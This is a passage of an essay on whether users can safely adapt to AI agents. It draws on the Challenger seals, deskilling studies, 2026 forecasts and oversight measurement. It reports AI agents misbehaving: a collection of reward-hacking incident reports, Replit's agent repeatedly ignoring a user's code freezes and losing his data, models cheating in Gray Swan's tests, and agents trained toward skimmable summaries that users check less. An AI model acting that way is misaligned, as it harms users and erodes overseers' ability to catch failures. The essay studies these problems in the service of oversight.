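### Rare losses and missing witnesses

A user's experience is also a misleading guide to the damage when most failures do little harm and a few do a great deal. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. A language model rated 40.7% of them negligible, 38.1% minor, 17.1% significant and 3.4% severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and like the Reddit complaints they probably over-represent dramatic failures.

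If those shares were accurate, someone who had experienced ten such incidents would still have about a 71% chance of never having seen a severe one. They might reasonably conclude that agents' mistakes are easy to repair. But if a negligible incident cost nothing, a minor one $10, a significant one $500 and a severe one $50,000, then severe incidents would cause about 95% of the total loss, even though a typical user would not have experienced one.

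Surveys of how people adapted may also miss those who were harmed most. Suppose 1,000 small firms adopt agents, and each year 2% of those still operating close because an agent failed. After five years, about 904 firms remain. A survey of those firms would include none of the firms that closed, and many respondents would truthfully say they had adapted well.

The list of technologies in the first premise has a similar bias, because people tend to remember the ones that turned out well. Refiners began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s. Drivers adapted easily because it made engines run better, but it was also poisoning children. The damage was slow and hard to connect to its cause, and the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped only in 2021, long after people had become used to it.

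### The Challenger seals

Even people who see warning signs can learn the wrong lesson from them if nothing terrible follows. In the space shuttle's booster rockets, rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments against hot gas. The design allowed for no damage to these rings, but after several flights engineers found that gas had burned the rings or blown past them. Each time, the shuttle had returned safely, and NASA kept flying.

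On one space shuttle flight, hot gas eroded an O-ring that sealed a booster joint to a depth of one-third of its radius. In tests, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials said there was a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger disaster, rejected this reasoning. A safety factor is how much more load a part can bear than engineers expect it to meet. Engineers had not expected the rings to erode at all, so the erosion showed that they did not understand the joint.

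On 28 January 1986, NASA launched *Challenger* in colder weather than on any earlier flight. The night before, engineers at the company that made the boosters had advised against it, because cold slows the rubber rings that seal the booster joints, but their managers overruled them. A joint failed and all seven people aboard died. The coldest earlier launches had all damaged the rings, while most of the warmer ones had not. People in the discussion before the launch missed this warning because they looked mainly at flights with damage.

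The shuttle had completed 24 missions before the disaster. By the exact version of the 3/*n* formula, 24 successes are compatible with losing almost 12% of flights. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or about 1.5%, so the true risk was well below that figure.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called this process the normalisation of deviance, in which people accept a departure from the rules, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes the new standard. Jason Lemkin was in a similar position when he kept working with Replit's agent after it had repeatedly ignored his code freezes. Each violation was evidence that the freeze did not work, though those that did no lasting harm could make violations seem harmless.

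### When practice with AI weakens a skill

People can also adapt to a tool by losing the abilities they need to check it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied this at four clinics in Poland that had introduced an AI system to mark possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. It compared colonoscopies done *without* AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

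The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the result. A fall of six percentage points is also unlikely to be chance. But the patients in the two periods may have differed, because nobody assigned them at random. The clinics also performed many more colonoscopies after the AI arrived, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. The study is a warning that skill may fade within months, but a randomised trial would be needed to confirm it.

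Anthropic ran a randomised trial in 2026 on a related problem, whether people fail to learn a skill when AI does the work. It recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who regularly used the programming language Python but did not know Trio, a library of ready-made Python code. Each engineer built two features with Trio and then took a quiz without AI. While building the features, half of the engineers had an AI assistant that could write the code on request.

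The group with AI finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance, and averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group that coded by hand. The scores differed most on questions about finding errors in code, the skill most needed to supervise a coding agent. Anthropic suspects that the engineers who coded by hand learned this skill by making mistakes and fixing them.

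How people used the assistant seemed to matter. The 12 who mostly had it write or fix their code averaged about 33% on the quiz. Another 12 used it to ask about concepts or to explain code, and averaged about 69%, slightly more than those without AI. However, people chose their own approach, so the higher-scoring group may have been more curious or capable to begin with. They also took the quiz minutes after the task, so it didn't measure what they would remember a month later.

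Neither study tested people supervising an agent over a long period. If the same thing happens to them, *d* will fall as *n* rises. Suppose a user notices 20% of failures during the first 300 actions but only 2% during the next 300. If they notice no failures in the first 300, the agent's failure rate could still be 5%. After another 300 apparently clean actions, it could still be about 4.5%. The user has learned almost nothing from the second 300 actions, though they may well feel twice as confident.

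Losing a skill is not always dangerous. Few people can now do long division quickly, but this seldom matters because calculators almost never make mistakes. A skill is worth keeping when a machine still fails in ways that someone with the skill could catch. For this reason, airlines require pilots to practise emergencies in simulators. This is another case of an institution protecting an ability that daily work does not maintain.

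### Two forecasts from 2026

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi think this loss of ability is already under way and sum up their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operator gets for the rare moments when it fails. They add that approvals can make the problem worse if developers use them to train agents. A tired user tends to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim. If the developer treats those approvals as signs of good work, training will produce more such summaries, and later users will check the agent's work even less.

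There are three replies to the claim that people will simply adapt to AI agents. First, a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions and keep track of a plan as it unfolds. Second, people already report losing concentration and skill. Third, agents are changing faster than people or researchers can learn about them.

The first reply works well against the comparison with search engines but less well against the one with aviation, because pilots also supervise machines that act in real time. The evidence for the second is thin. One study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but people who hand over the writing would do less mental work at the time whether or not they lose any lasting ability. The third is stronger because models differ so much, although change can also help users. Claude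 Opus 5.5 cheated less than Opus 5 in Gray Swan's tests, and users did not have to learn anything to benefit.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, are more hopeful about institutions. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of society's transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. Two of them compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They regard existing institutions as a source of stability that also needs serious reform, and call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

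Resilience means limiting the damage from failures that nobody prevents. If an agent has a 1% chance of destroying a database worth $50,000, the expected loss is $500 each time it has the opportunity. A backup that can be restored for $500 reduces this to $5 without making the agent more reliable or its user more attentive. Lemkin recovered his data because Replit had kept earlier versions of his project. But a backup cannot retrieve a confidential email that has been sent, and it helps only if somebody notices the loss before the backup expires.

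The two forecasts concern different things, so both could be right. Mitchell and her colleagues describe what may happen to a person who approves an agent's actions all day, while Kapoor and his colleagues describe how fast whole societies change. Mitchell's proposed remedies are also institutional changes. Her group wants employers to schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks, have them work regularly without AI, and make sure that nobody reviews output they would benefit from approving. The group also suggests planting known errors in an agent's work to test whether its supervisor still catches them.

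Their real disagreement is about whether adaptation can keep pace. Slow organisational change makes people safer only if organisations also wait to give agents dangerous powers. A hospital that takes five years to approve an agent has that time to prepare, but if its staff start using one next week and the hospital takes five years to write its rules, they are unprotected for almost five years. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) judge that organisations running American critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks. Many individual users do not have to wait for an organisation to approve an agent.

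### What a sound forecast would need

To predict from history how safely people will use agents, a forecaster would first have to set a rule for choosing comparison cases before looking at how they turned out. Choosing "technologies that act on their own and whose failures are hard to see" would include both the faulty navigation on the *Royal Majesty* and modern airliners, while choosing "technologies we now use safely" would guarantee an optimistic prediction. The forecaster would also have to count the harm people suffered while adapting.

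The forecast would then depend on whether agents share the conditions that allowed aviation to improve.

| Condition | Commercial aviation | AI agents in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone counts the uses as well as the failures | Airlines record flights and boardings | Developers record sessions but publish only selected figures |
| Failures come to light | A crash is almost impossible to miss | Users overlook many failures |
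| Lessons stay relevant | Aircraft types last for decades | Models can change within months |
| Outsiders investigate | Governments do, though many final reports never appear | Mostly users, journalists and the developers themselves |
| Someone can enforce a remedy | Regulators can ground an aircraft | Developers can change an agent for everyone, but outsiders seldom can |

The last row includes one advantage for agents. A developer can correct a fault for every user in a day, while an airline may need years to refit its fleet. If developers learned of serious failures promptly, agents could improve much faster than aircraft did.

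Measuring whether agents are improving is possible, but it would take a lot of work. By Kalra and Paddock's method, estimating a failure rate to within 20% requires about 96 failures. If one session in 1,000 causes serious harm, reviewers would have to examine about 96,000 randomly chosen sessions, and repeat this after each important change to the model. Automatic graders could do most of the reading, but people would have to check a sample of their judgements, including sessions the graders had called harmless.

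Total harm can rise even as the rate of harm falls. If the risk per action halved in ten years, as the risk per boarding did in aviation, but people had agents take ten times as many actions, total harm would be five times as large. The forecast should therefore give both the rate and the total.

Researchers would also need to measure how many planted errors users catch. If serious harm became rarer and users still caught as many planted errors, the agent would have become more reliable without people losing their ability to supervise it. If users caught fewer, the reduction in harm would depend entirely on the agent, and the next model could reverse it before anyone noticed.
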